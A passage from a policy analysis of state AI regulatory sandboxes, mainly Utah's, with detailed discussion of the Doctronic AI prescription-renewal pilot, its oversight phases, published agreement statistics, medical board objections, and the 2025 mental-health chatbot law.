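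Doctronic's contract also protects doctors. Each refill goes out under a licensed physician's name, and the division agrees not to discipline that physician for being the named prescriber, provided the physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The office's FAQ therefore overstates the safeguards under this contract when it tells patients that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched" and that an accountable practitioner stands behind every order. A patient could still sue the physician for malpractice.

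Patients also keep all their legal remedies against the company. The company agrees to cover any losses that the office and the division suffer because of the trial, and the statute frees the state of responsibility for what participants do. If the AI hurts a patient, the company is supposed to pay, but the patient has to prove the claim and the company has to have the money. The office says that participants must therefore carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enroll any patients. Self-insurance is weaker protection when the participant is a start-up.

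### What users and the state find out

When a patient asks Doctronic for a refill, the company must give its name and contact details and disclose that the patient is dealing with generative AI. It must also explain exactly how it will use and share the patient's data, and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this notice before continuing. The statute requires an agreement to list "any required disclosures to consumers," but the office decides what those are.

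Every month, Doctronic tells the office how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. Including denials is sensible because wrongly refusing refills can also harm patients. The company also sends a random sample of cases without patients' names, and reports complaints and any bad health outcomes it learns of. Within 30 days of the end of the trial, it must submit a final report that covers injuries and lawsuits.

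The office now expects more than this from health companies, including a public report each quarter. The report should compare how often human reviewers disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with one another. The first rate is hard to interpret without the second. If two doctors would differ on 5 refills out of 100, an AI that differs from a doctor on 5 is not obviously worse than a doctor. The company also writes an annual report by the end of the eleventh month, and can use it to ask for more time or a change in the law.

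The office uses these reports to help decide how closely humans must watch the AI. In the prescription trials, a physician at first reviews every refill the AI recommends before it goes to the pharmacist. If the company meets the benchmarks in its contract, the office can let the AI send refills to pharmacists directly, with physicians checking afterward. The state can also tighten the terms after a trial begins. Doctronic's original contract let the company move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, and the office later changed this to 250 for each group of drugs.

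Either side can end Doctronic's contract at any time and for any reason. Utah's office can stop a participant because the early numbers look worrying, whereas a regulator usually has to show that an ordinary licensed business broke a rule before stopping it. If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, the office can ask for a repair plan. If the plan isn't good enough, the contract becomes void and the division can enforce the rules as usual.

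### The 2026 amendments

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (H.B. 320), which took effect on May 6, 2026, lets a company get two 12-month extensions of its sandbox agreement instead of one. The first agreement still lasts at most 12 months, so the maximum is now three years. The underlying act expires on July 1, 2027 under the 2025 amendments, so a 12-month agreement signed in October 2026 would outlast it unless lawmakers renew the act. Courts, public schools and universities, and local governments can now also sign agreements, which earlier involved only state agencies. For instance, a company whose product conflicts with a city's rule can now negotiate with the city through the sandbox.

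The bill also created the joint interpretation agreement, in which a company, the office and the relevant agency settle in writing how an existing law applies to an AI product. For example, a company may not know whether its chatbot's advice counts as therapy. If the agency agrees that it doesn't, the company can go ahead without the state relaxing any rule. If the agency thinks it does, the company can change the product or ask for a waiver. This should help the small companies that, as Empey told Kansas senators, came to a sandbox and learned they had never needed relief.

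A company seeking an interpretation must meet the same five conditions as one seeking a waiver, and it accepts the same audits and time limits. One clause refers to granting "regulatory mitigation" through either kind of agreement, but the definition of an interpretation covers only clarifying the law. The definition is probably the better guide, because otherwise there would be little reason to have two kinds. Oddly, an interpretation lapses after three years at most, even if the law it interprets hasn't changed. Only the company and the government bodies sign it, so a judge hearing a customer's lawsuit could probably read the law differently.

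H.B. 320 requires the office to audit participants regularly, which the 2024 text did not, but it removed the office's duty to set benchmarks with participants and assess the outcomes. The office also no longer has to consider whether an applicant's technology is relevant to its learning agenda, the list of subjects it has chosen to study. Agreements no longer have to limit the number of users and the area of a test, although the office's public description of the sandbox still lists these limits among the things every agreement must spell out.

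The legislature also repealed a section on participants' duties. FindLaw's *Participation in Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory* reproduces the old text, which required companies to immediately report any incident involving consumer harm, a privacy breach or unauthorized use of data. Reporting duties now depend on the office's rules and each contract. For its newer trials, the office describes a 24-hour deadline for reporting severe injuries, data breaches and critical failures, after which human physicians go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's contract was written when the statute still set the deadline, and its own clause on reporting bad outcomes doesn't include one.

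Utah's protections now depend more on the office's judgment and less on the statute. So far this has worked reasonably well on paper, because the office asks for more than the old law required. A future director less interested in oversight could more easily ask for less.

### Texas and Delaware

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), chapter 553 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, took effect on January 1, 2026. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, runs the program in consultation with the state's AI council. A company needs approval from the department and from any agency that would normally regulate it. The company must describe the system, assess its benefits and its possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it would deal with anything that went wrong. Unlike Utah, Texas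 does not list conditions that an applicant must satisfy or ask whether the company has enough money to meet its obligations.

A test in Texas can last up to 36 months, and the department can extend it for good cause any number of times. The state cannot fine participants or suspend their licenses for breaking a waived rule. Core prohibitions still apply, including bans on AI built to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully.

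Each participant sends the department a quarterly report with performance figures, an update on how the system is handling risks, and consumer feedback. If the AI poses an undue risk to the public, or breaks federal law or a state rule that Texas has not waived, the council or the relevant agency can recommend that the department remove the participant.

| | Utah | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Legal relief | Cure periods, lower fines or exemptions, negotiated case by case | No punishment by the attorney general or state agencies for breaking waived rules |
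| Length | 12 months, plus up to two 12-month extensions | 36 months, plus extensions for good cause |
| Reports to the state | As each contract provides; monthly for Doctronic | Quarterly |
| Audits by the state | Mandatory and regular | No duty in the sandbox law |
| Notice to users | As the office's rules and each contract provide | No duty in the sandbox law |
| Publication of results | Annual report to a legislative committee; contracts online; quarterly public reports expected from health companies | Annual report to the legislature; companies' sensitive information stays confidential |
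| Loss if a user is harmed | Company liable under ordinary law; state not responsible; insurance or self-insurance in health trials | Sandbox law does not address private lawsuits or require insurance |

The last row leaves some uncertainty in Texas. The sandbox law restrains only the attorney general and state agencies, so an injured person can presumably still sue. It is less clear how a court would rule if the claim depended on showing that the company broke a rule the state had waived.

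Delaware plans a sandbox in which companies would test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. ETO and the law firm Hooper Lundy counted Delaware among the states that already had a sandbox. But if Manatt's more specific account is right, Delaware had no program that companies could enter as of January 2026, and the state still had to decide how long tests would last, the reporting requirements and the legal relief.

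Utah has signed agreements with at least seven companies. ElizaChat and the dental company Dentacor came early, followed by Doctronic and Legion Health, which both handle prescription renewals. In October 2026 the state added three more health trials (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla Health will diagnose and treat mild acne, and Expect Fitness will offer physical therapy. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes the therapy as postpartum care. Some of the seven agreements may have ended, since ElizaChat's first year ended in December 2025. It is unclear how many companies Texas has admitted, but the department must give the number in its annual report to the legislature.

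### What the state has to learn

A sandbox law can give companies relief without ensuring that the state learns much. To help the state learn, Utah's office must set a learning agenda, audit participants, and report every year before November 30 on its findings, its agreements and the legislation it recommends.

The audits matter most, because without them the office would depend on figures the companies compile. The statute doesn't define what an audit has to cover, so a quick reading of the monthly reports might qualify. But according to its FAQ, the office verifies key figures, and independent auditing firms and academic health organizations examine records of the AI's decisions and test its safeguards. In October 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships with third-party evaluators, who will also vet new proposals. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more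 healthcare processes* (2026) reported that the office had signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organizations to test tools and report back.

In Texas, the main way the department must learn from the sandbox is by writing an annual report, which has to cover the systems' overall performance and recommend changes to the law. The department draws on participants' quarterly reports, twelve from each company over a full 36-month test, but doesn't have to check any of them. It can demand more before it approves a company, so the program could turn out better than the statute requires. As written, though, the law guarantees companies a good deal of relief without ensuring that the state learns much.

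Of the four parts of safety capacity, Utah is strongest on power to act, at least over companies in the sandbox. It also has good access to information, but only about the product itself. Doctronic has to log every decision its AI makes and keep the logs open to review, which is more than most regulators get. But many AI products run on a model developed by another company, which has no agreement with the state, so the office could find out that a product gives bad answers without being able to find out why.

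The Doctronic contract was weak on independence because the company influenced both the AI's decisions and the human judgments that the state would compare them with. The reports draw on the observations of Doctronic's own physicians, and a pharmacist with doubts about a refill takes them to a Doctronic physician. The office describes a stricter arrangement for its newer acne and physical therapy trials, in which two independent Utah-licensed physicians approve every prescription at first. Before a company can apply for lighter review, its AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and must not miss any case that it should have refused.

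Neither state's law requires technical staff or requires a trial to address a question it could answer. Medical researchers normally decide before a trial what result would count as failure. Utah's contracts partly do this by setting benchmarks, but the statute has not required benchmarks since H.B. 320.

### What a state cannot waive

A state sandbox has no effect on federal law. Utah's agreements cover only state rules on professional practice, and according to the office's FAQ, they don't interfere with the Food and Drug Administration's authority over medical products, including software. If the agency decided that a prescription system was a medical device that needed its clearance, a contract with Utah would be no defense. Utah also could not decide by itself to let an AI prescribe opioids, because federal law also governs who may prescribe controlled substances. A company that wants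 relief from federal rules needs it from Congress or a federal agency, which is why Senator Cruz has proposed a federal sandbox.

State relief also applies only within that state. Doctronic's contract covers renewals for Utah residents through pharmacists licensed in Utah, so the company would need a separate agreement, or a change in the law, to do the same in Idaho. The relief can also end early in Utah. If a new law makes part of the contract unenforceable, the office can require the company to accept new terms, and the contract ends if the two sides can't agree on them.

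Only the legislature, or the responsible agency through rulemaking, can change the rule that the office has set aside. A successful trial doesn't entitle Doctronic to continue or exempt its competitors from the rule. When the last extension runs out, the old rule applies again unless one of them has changed it.

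## What Utah's AI prescription pilots have shown

Doctronic's prescription pilot is the fullest test so far of a state AI sandbox. Utah officials announced it on January 6, 2026, in the Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. They promised to track whether patients got refills on time and kept taking their medicine, how satisfied patients were, what went wrong, and what the service cost, and to publish the findings. Utah was interested in renewals because they make up about 80 percent of medication activity, and a patient whose prescription lapses may stop taking the drug. Eleven months after the announcement, the state has data on how often doctors agree with the AI, but hardly any on how patients fared.

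### How a renewal works

The contract between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists 192 drugs, most of them common treatments for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list also includes birth control pills, blood thinners and steroids. Doctronic left out controlled substances, short courses of antibiotics, and injectable drugs, including insulin.

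A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification company and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name on the label to the patient, then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah. Otherwise, a chatbot asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether they have had the lab tests required for it. It also asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, and recent changes in health.

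The AI then applies clinical guidelines. It can approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It must pass the case on if the answers conflict, the case is too complex, or the patient may be having a complication. Patients can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

At launch, Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and offered a free video visit with a physician to patients whose requests the AI did not clear, according to Medical Economics (2026). The company said the $4 covered identity checks and record retrieval. Its proposal, which is part of the contract, had promised that patients would pay nothing for identity checks.

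The contract sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every one afterward.
3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The company also analyzes escalated cases every quarter and reviews the whole system once a year.

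Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of a 10 percent sample, which would be much weaker than the contract requires.

The office later switched to requiring 250 prescriptions per drug group, which made phase one longer. If the groups are the nine classes on the contract's drug list, Doctronic needs about 2,250 reviewed renewals before every drug can reach phase two. The change is an improvement because a few hundred easy renewals of blood pressure pills no longer count as evidence about blood thinners.

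Doctronic's contract doesn't set a passing score. In phase one, the company must measure how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Only physician agreement gives much information about safety. Phase three adds measures of patient satisfaction and speed, but not of patients' health. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs under a later agreement, must meet fixed thresholds. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

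Doctronic's main evidence before launch was its own study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. These results are encouraging for urgent care, where patients arrive with new complaints, but they are weaker evidence on whether a patient should keep taking a drug they have taken for years.

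### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from phase one, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarized. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9 percent. Physicians thought the AI was right to escalate in 69 percent of the cases it passed on and overly cautious in 31 percent.

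It helps to convert these figures into shares of all requests:

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 0.72 × 0.91 | About 66% |
| AI recommends renewal, first physician wants more information | 0.72 × 0.09 | About 6% |
| AI escalates, physician thinks it was right to | 0.28 × 0.69 | About 19% |
| AI escalates, physician thinks it was too cautious | 0.28 × 0.31 | About 9% |

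The AI and the first physician both favored renewal for about two-thirds of patients. The second row matters most for safety because those renewals would have gone to the pharmacy in a later phase, even though the first physician was not ready to approve them.

A second physician then reviewed those doubtful cases and agreed with the AI's decision in most of them. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician thought so raises the rate from 91 to 97 percent. Fierce Healthcare attributes the difference to the disagreement one would expect between two doctors, which is probably part of the explanation. But the second review could only raise the rate, because it covered only cases where the first physician had objected. A second review of the renewals that the first physician approved would probably have led to some objections too.

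The office also told the medical board, in the slide presentation *Healthcare AI* (State of Utah), that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is the right comparison, but the slides don't explain how the office measured agreement. The result would be convincing if two physicians had judged the same random sample without seeing each other's answers.

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the AI had recommended only 100 renewals, an observed agreement rate of 91 percent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 84 to 95 percent.

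The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company wants its AI to pass. The American College of Physicians has also warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too much. The reviewers questioned about one renewal in eleven, so they didn't approve everything automatically, but they may have agreed with the AI more often than they would have if they had judged each patient before seeing its answer.

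The physicians also judged the renewals from information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new heart drug and the pharmacy records did not show it, both the physician and the AI would miss it, and the case would count as agreement. Alan Smith, the doctor who chairs the medical board, raised the same problem at the board's May meeting.

### What no reported harm means

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its AI and physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk." An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

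If none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, that result would be compatible with a true rate of serious harm anywhere from zero to about 1.2 percent, or 12 patients in every 1,000. The upper figure, which would be unacceptable for routine refills, is a 95 percent limit. At a true rate of 1.2 percent, the chance of seeing no cases among 250 patients would be (1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of patients observed without harm, here 3/250.

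Even this limit applies to the AI and a physician working together, because in phase one a physician could stop any bad renewal. It also holds only if someone reports the harm. A patient who has a stroke two months after a renewal may never connect the two, and Doctronic only has to report the bad outcomes it learns of.

Phase one suggests that the AI can collect enough information for a doctor to approve most renewals, and that it tends to be cautious when unsure. This could already save doctors time. It is still unknown whether the AI can safely send renewals that no doctor has seen.

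The state knows even less about the benefits. The office said in the same update that it had no robust evidence of them, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. People had told it they liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return for a second or third prescription, which shows that they find the service convenient, but not that it has kept anyone on a drug they would otherwise have stopped taking.

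### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, all of them doctors or physician assistants, asked the office to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also objected to treating refills as paperwork, because a doctor who renews a prescription has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose still suits the patient. Without that check, a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

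Boyd and Mark Steinagel, who directs the Division of Professional Licensing, refused the next day. Their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), pointed out that a physician was still approving every refill. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, a good number of which the state had adopted. They invited the board to look at the data as it came in, but reminded its members that their role was advisory. In a footnote, they added that the members should not have written the letter outside a public meeting.

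The board then ratified the letter in public on May 21. The vote was unanimous among those present, including two public members who had not signed the letter, according to the board's minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026). ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Smith, speaking only for himself, later said the state had in effect told the board "you don't have a say in it."

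I think each side was right about a different phase.

The state had the stronger argument about phase one. While a physician approves every renewal, suspending the pilot would remove little risk and would stop the flow of data. But Boyd and Steinagel's reply relied on that safeguard, so it doesn't apply to phases two and three, which remove it. The board's objection is a much stronger argument for keeping the pilot in phase one until better evidence arrives than for suspending it.

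In June the board heard from outside experts, including the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors. Its representatives said their guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician and they had written nothing for AI that acts alone, according to the June minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026). James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had begun with how to do this instead of whether to do it. The working group that now comments on new proposals grew out of these meetings.

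### How much a prescriber needs to know

The medical argument depends on what the AI is compared with. The board compared it with a doctor who reassesses the patient at each refill. In a May 6 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared it with a covering clinician who works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, as often happens in practice. Utah pharmacists can also use their own records to dispense an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

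The memo addressed the criticism that Doctronic's AI did not have patients' full medical records. Surescripts can show that a patient has been collecting metformin, a diabetes drug, but not that the patient's kidneys are failing, which could make the drug dangerous. The office considered requiring a full record or a free video visit before any renewal, leaving things as they were, or having Doctronic recommend a record transfer or a visit on the first or second use and write down why a patient declined. It chose the last option, arguing that an absolute requirement would shut out many of the people the service might help most, since about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

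The office acknowledged the weakness of its own comparison. Without records, an emergency doctor can at least examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Past records matter most in long-term treatment, the setting Doctronic serves.

Two of the memo's other arguments are less persuasive. One is that full records would add little safety because a physician reviews every renewal in phase one, but physicians will no longer do so in phase two. The other is that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine lab tests. The list includes metformin, several statins and several blood pressure drugs, though, and the office itself cites these kinds of drugs as examples of where recent lab results matter.

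The same memo proposed some useful changes, including taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery, and would refer the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any question. The first fill would last 30 days, and patients would have to see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year after that, with current lab results on file. The office proposed similar checks for steroids and one diuretic. It also wanted Doctronic to delete the statement in its terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," and to stop capping damages for claims over AI renewals at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

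By October, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, from the program, according to its FAQ. It had also barred companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

These changes count in favor of the sandbox, because the office could tighten the terms within weeks of a complaint. But the malpractice disclaimer and the heart drug had both passed the review before launch, and the problems came out only through criticism from doctors and pharmacists. The office credits public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards for the drug changes.

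### Critics from outside Utah

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, credited the pilot in March for its escalation rules and its limits on using patients' data. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she also pointed to the thin evidence before launch and the lack of plans for independent evaluation. Another worry was that even a perfectly accurate refill system could lead patients to miss visits. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and they may find something else wrong during the visit. The office later brought Mello onto its health care advisory group.

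Public Citizen (2026), a national consumer group, backed the board's call for suspension in May. It argued that doctors under pressure to work quickly might rubber-stamp the AI's output, and asked medical boards to require records of when clinicians override an AI. The May figures include some of this information, but only as averages.

In its June 25 letter, the American College of Physicians asked for the independent validation described earlier and for evaluators to look for problems the AI misses, wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, and worse results for groups that medicine has served badly. The state office saw the 9 percent of renewals that were questioned as a sign of mild disagreement, while the College saw it as a reason to keep physicians involved. Both readings are possible, because the published percentages don't show what a second look at the patients' full records would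 have found.

### The Food and Drug Administration

States license doctors, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. An AI that decides whether a patient keeps getting a drug could fall under either authority. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state authority. ABC News reported that they would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Several legal scholars cited by Public Citizen think such a system is probably a medical device.

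The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That removes an immediate legal threat, although the agency could change its mind. It isn't evidence that the AI is safe, because an agency can leave a product alone without examining any data on it. The FDA's inaction makes Utah's own supervision more important.

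### The October expansion

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced three more health pilots, from August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness. Nolla's is the biggest legal step because its AI can write a patient's first prescription for a condition that the AI itself has diagnosed. Nolla treats only adults with acne that isn't severe, uses only topical drugs, and limits the AI to treatments that people have approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It may be medically safer than some of Doctronic's renewals, since a wrong acne cream will usually do less damage than a wrong blood thinner.

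| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose and treat milder acne |
| Physician approves first | 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physician checks every case afterward | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients, daily |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
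| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed refusals |

Doctronic's 91 percent would fall well short of Legion's first pass mark, and so would 97 percent. A fixed pass mark is better than none, but an AI can still pass by luck. One with a true agreement rate of 97 percent would clear Legion's first test about one time in eight. A 99 percent target also favors reviewers who defer to the AI when the reviewers work for the company and careful doctors would disagree with each other on several cases in a hundred.

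Nolla's requirement that the AI miss no case it should have refused is the most interesting one, because it counts the dangerous mistakes separately. Its weakness is the small number of patients. If the AI missed no refusals in 100 patients, the true rate of missed refusals could still be as high as about 3 percent, by the rule of three.

The expansion answers some of the critics' objections. The medical board had a chance to comment before Nolla launched. Outside evaluators, with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health among the partners, will test tools and report back. That check matters for Nolla because its chief medical advisor is on the physician team overseeing its pilot. The office had begun an independent review of Doctronic's data by the summer. These arrangements address the complaint that companies were evaluating their own tools, if the evaluators see the underlying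 cases and can publish what they find.

The complaint that Utah is moving too fast remains unanswered. Utah approved AI that may eventually write first prescriptions and care plans without human review, Vaidya reported, while Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after launch. The Doctronic pilot had not yet shown what happens when no doctor checks first. The number of proposals is also growing. The office asked the medical board for help with about 40 of them, and each one takes clinical reviewers' time away from monitoring existing pilots.

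Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. This is the company's own figure from before the pilot, so it is about as useful to Utah as Doctronic's urgent-care study was. As of October 8, the pilots with August AI and Expect Fitness had not begun. Doctronic's first 12-month term ended in October, and the office said it would have to decide whether to continue that pilot.

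On November 24 the office and State Representative Dave Shallenberger posted a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the AI's output for the particular patient before it reaches them. Phase one of the Doctronic pilot would meet that definition, but phase two would not, because the physician reviews the output only after it reaches the patient.

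### Data that would settle the question

The state could supply some of the missing evidence at little cost by publishing the number of patients, prescriptions and disagreements in each drug group. The patient count matters as well as the prescription count because one person renewing three drugs provides less evidence than three people renewing one each.

A better test of agreement would use a random sample of all the AI's decisions, including those the first physician approved. Two physicians who don't work for the company would judge each case separately, using the patient's full medical record and without seeing the AI's answer. This would show how often the AI renews a drug that an informed doctor would stop, and whether doctors working from the same record do any better.

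Serious mistakes may be too rare for a random sample to catch, so evaluators should also look for them deliberately. Actors or simulated patients could request refills that have become dangerous, playing, for example, a blood thinner patient who has started taking ibuprofen or a woman on a blood pressure drug who has recently become pregnant. In some cases the patient should mention the danger only if the AI asks the right question. A few hundred such cases would show more about what the AI misses than thousands of routine refills.

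Finally, Utah needs to know what happens to patients. The strongest design would randomly assign eligible requests to the AI or to an ordinary clinician, then use pharmacy and hospital records to compare missed doses, emergency visits and deaths over the following months. Randomizing would also address the office's concern that people who choose an AI refill service may differ from those who don't. The trial would have to be large, because showing that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients takes about 3,000 patients, none of whom were seriously harmed. If ordinary care harmed 1 patient in 1,000, reliably detecting a doubling of that rate would take more than 20,000 patients in each group.

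A pilot of 1,250 patients can find common problems but can't rule out rare ones. The state could then let the AI work alone only on drugs for which a mistake does little harm, while physicians keep approving the rest. Before then, the office should state in writing how many missed dangers would stop the pilot, and have someone Doctronic doesn't pay count them.

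## Whether sandboxes lead to better laws

The results of the Doctronic pilot will matter to patients outside it only if lawmakers use them. Utah has promised to learn from such tests since its AI office opened in July 2024, when TechBuzz News reported that the office would gather "experimental data from companies and academics" to find out which policies work before recommending any to the legislature. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) described the same plan two years later, in which companies test products under oversight tailored to each one while officials study where the state might need more rules.

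The main safety argument for sandboxes is that they lead to better laws. The trials themselves protect only the few people who use the products. Utah's record is the best test of this argument. The office has finished two studies, one on mental-health chatbots and one on how people can tell real images and documents from fakes. After each, the legislature passed a law that added protections for the public. As far as the dates and documents show, a trial contributed little to the first law and nothing to the second.

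### The mental-health chatbot law

Utah's statute puts the sandbox inside the learning laboratory, but the Utah Office of AI Policy has treated the two as separate work. The slides for its *August Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing* (2024) call them "Two Distinct Processes." Staff use the laboratory to study a topic with outsiders and recommend policy, and the sandbox to negotiate relief for individual companies and observe what happens.

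The office chose mental health as its first topic. It told lawmakers that Utah had a sustained rise in mental-health problems, especially among young people, and too few services to treat them. The topic also had to be small enough for a new office to handle and have a realistic chance of leading to a law or regulation. A draft bill was already expected to circulate by the end of the year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*, written the month the office opened. Because the office picked topics partly for their chance of producing a law, the law that followed the study is weaker evidence of learning than it seems.

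The office began consulting on July 1, 2024, and planned to take 60 days. A core group of eight to ten academics, practitioners and insurers would generate ideas, and 50 to 100 therapists, AI experts, parents and advocates would work through them. Anyone could comment by email or in public meetings, and well-known experts would vouch for the approach.

The office also surveyed Utah therapists. Sixteen percent used AI in their practice, 15 percent had clients who reported using AI tools for their mental health, and 5 percent had clients who reported harm from such tools. If the therapists who heard of harm were all among those whose clients reported using the tools, about a third of therapists with such clients had heard of harm. That is a reason to worry, but the survey doesn't measure how many clients were harmed, and it leaves out people who use a chatbot instead of a therapist.

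The Utah Office of AI Policy considered three models for regulating the chatbots before it settled on recommendations, according to its *Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing* (2024). The state could treat a chatbot like a person who needs a license, like a medical device that must pass trials, or like ordinary software whose makers follow good practice.

The Utah Office of AI Policy gave lawmakers the recommendations on October 16, in *Generative AI in Mental Health* (2024). The sandbox had no participants yet, so the evidence had to come from elsewhere. The staff had spoken to hundreds of people and reviewed the scientific literature, which showed that some AI tools were safe and effective and others weren't. They also cited press reports of harm. In one, a researcher told a chatbot she wanted to jump off a cliff, and it praised her for looking after her health. In another, an eating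 disorder helpline shut down a chatbot that had given bad advice.

ElizaChat became the first on December 2, 47 days later. Schools can offer teenagers its app for talking about relationships, emotions and personal goals. According to TechBuzz News (2024), the company would start with trusted testers, including the AI office itself, and add users gradually. By March 2025 the legislature had passed the chatbot law, H.B. 452 (Utah News Dispatch, *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*, 2025). That left about three months for a small early test to influence the bill.

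The law's content supports the same conclusion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) and a comparison of state laws by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board show that it closely follows the October proposals.

| Proposed in October 2024 | What Utah did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ban the sale of transcripts and client data | H.B. 452 bars companies from selling or sharing users' data |
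| Restrict advertising | H.B. 452 requires chatbots to label advertisements and bars companies from using what a user types to target them |
| Make apps disclose what they are and what they can do | H.B. 452 requires a clear disclosure that the chatbot is AI |
| Protect developers who follow safety practices from some legal claims | H.B. 452 creates such a protection, called a safe harbor |
| Clarify how therapists may use AI | The office and the licensing division issued guidance in April 2025 |

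The rules on data and advertising clearly stem from experience with social media. KSL's *The trust factor* reports that Busse, who has led Utah's legal fights with TikTok, Meta and Snap, sees AI companies adopting the same business model of collecting data and making money from it.

The guidance for therapists could not have drawn much on ElizaChat either, because it concerns how professionals use AI and the app is for students. Utah Policy's *Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announces best practices from groundbreaking study* says the guidance came from a study that the office did with the licensing division. LaShawn Williams, a clinical social worker, told KUER that the guidance matched what she and other providers already knew, though she was glad to have it from the state (*Utah's AI office laid out mental health best practices*, 2025).

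ElizaChat most likely contributed to the law's safe harbor. In October the office suggested protecting developers who followed clinical best practices, kept humans involved until they had established safety, watched for bad outcomes, and accepted an outside audit. These are roughly the conditions of a sandbox agreement, made into a standing rule. ElizaChat must have been negotiating before it signed, and Boyd told KUER that the company feared its chatbot might accidentally stray into licensed therapy, the same problem the office was trying to solve. Talking to the company may well have helped the office understand that problem better, but they could have talked without a waiver or a trial.

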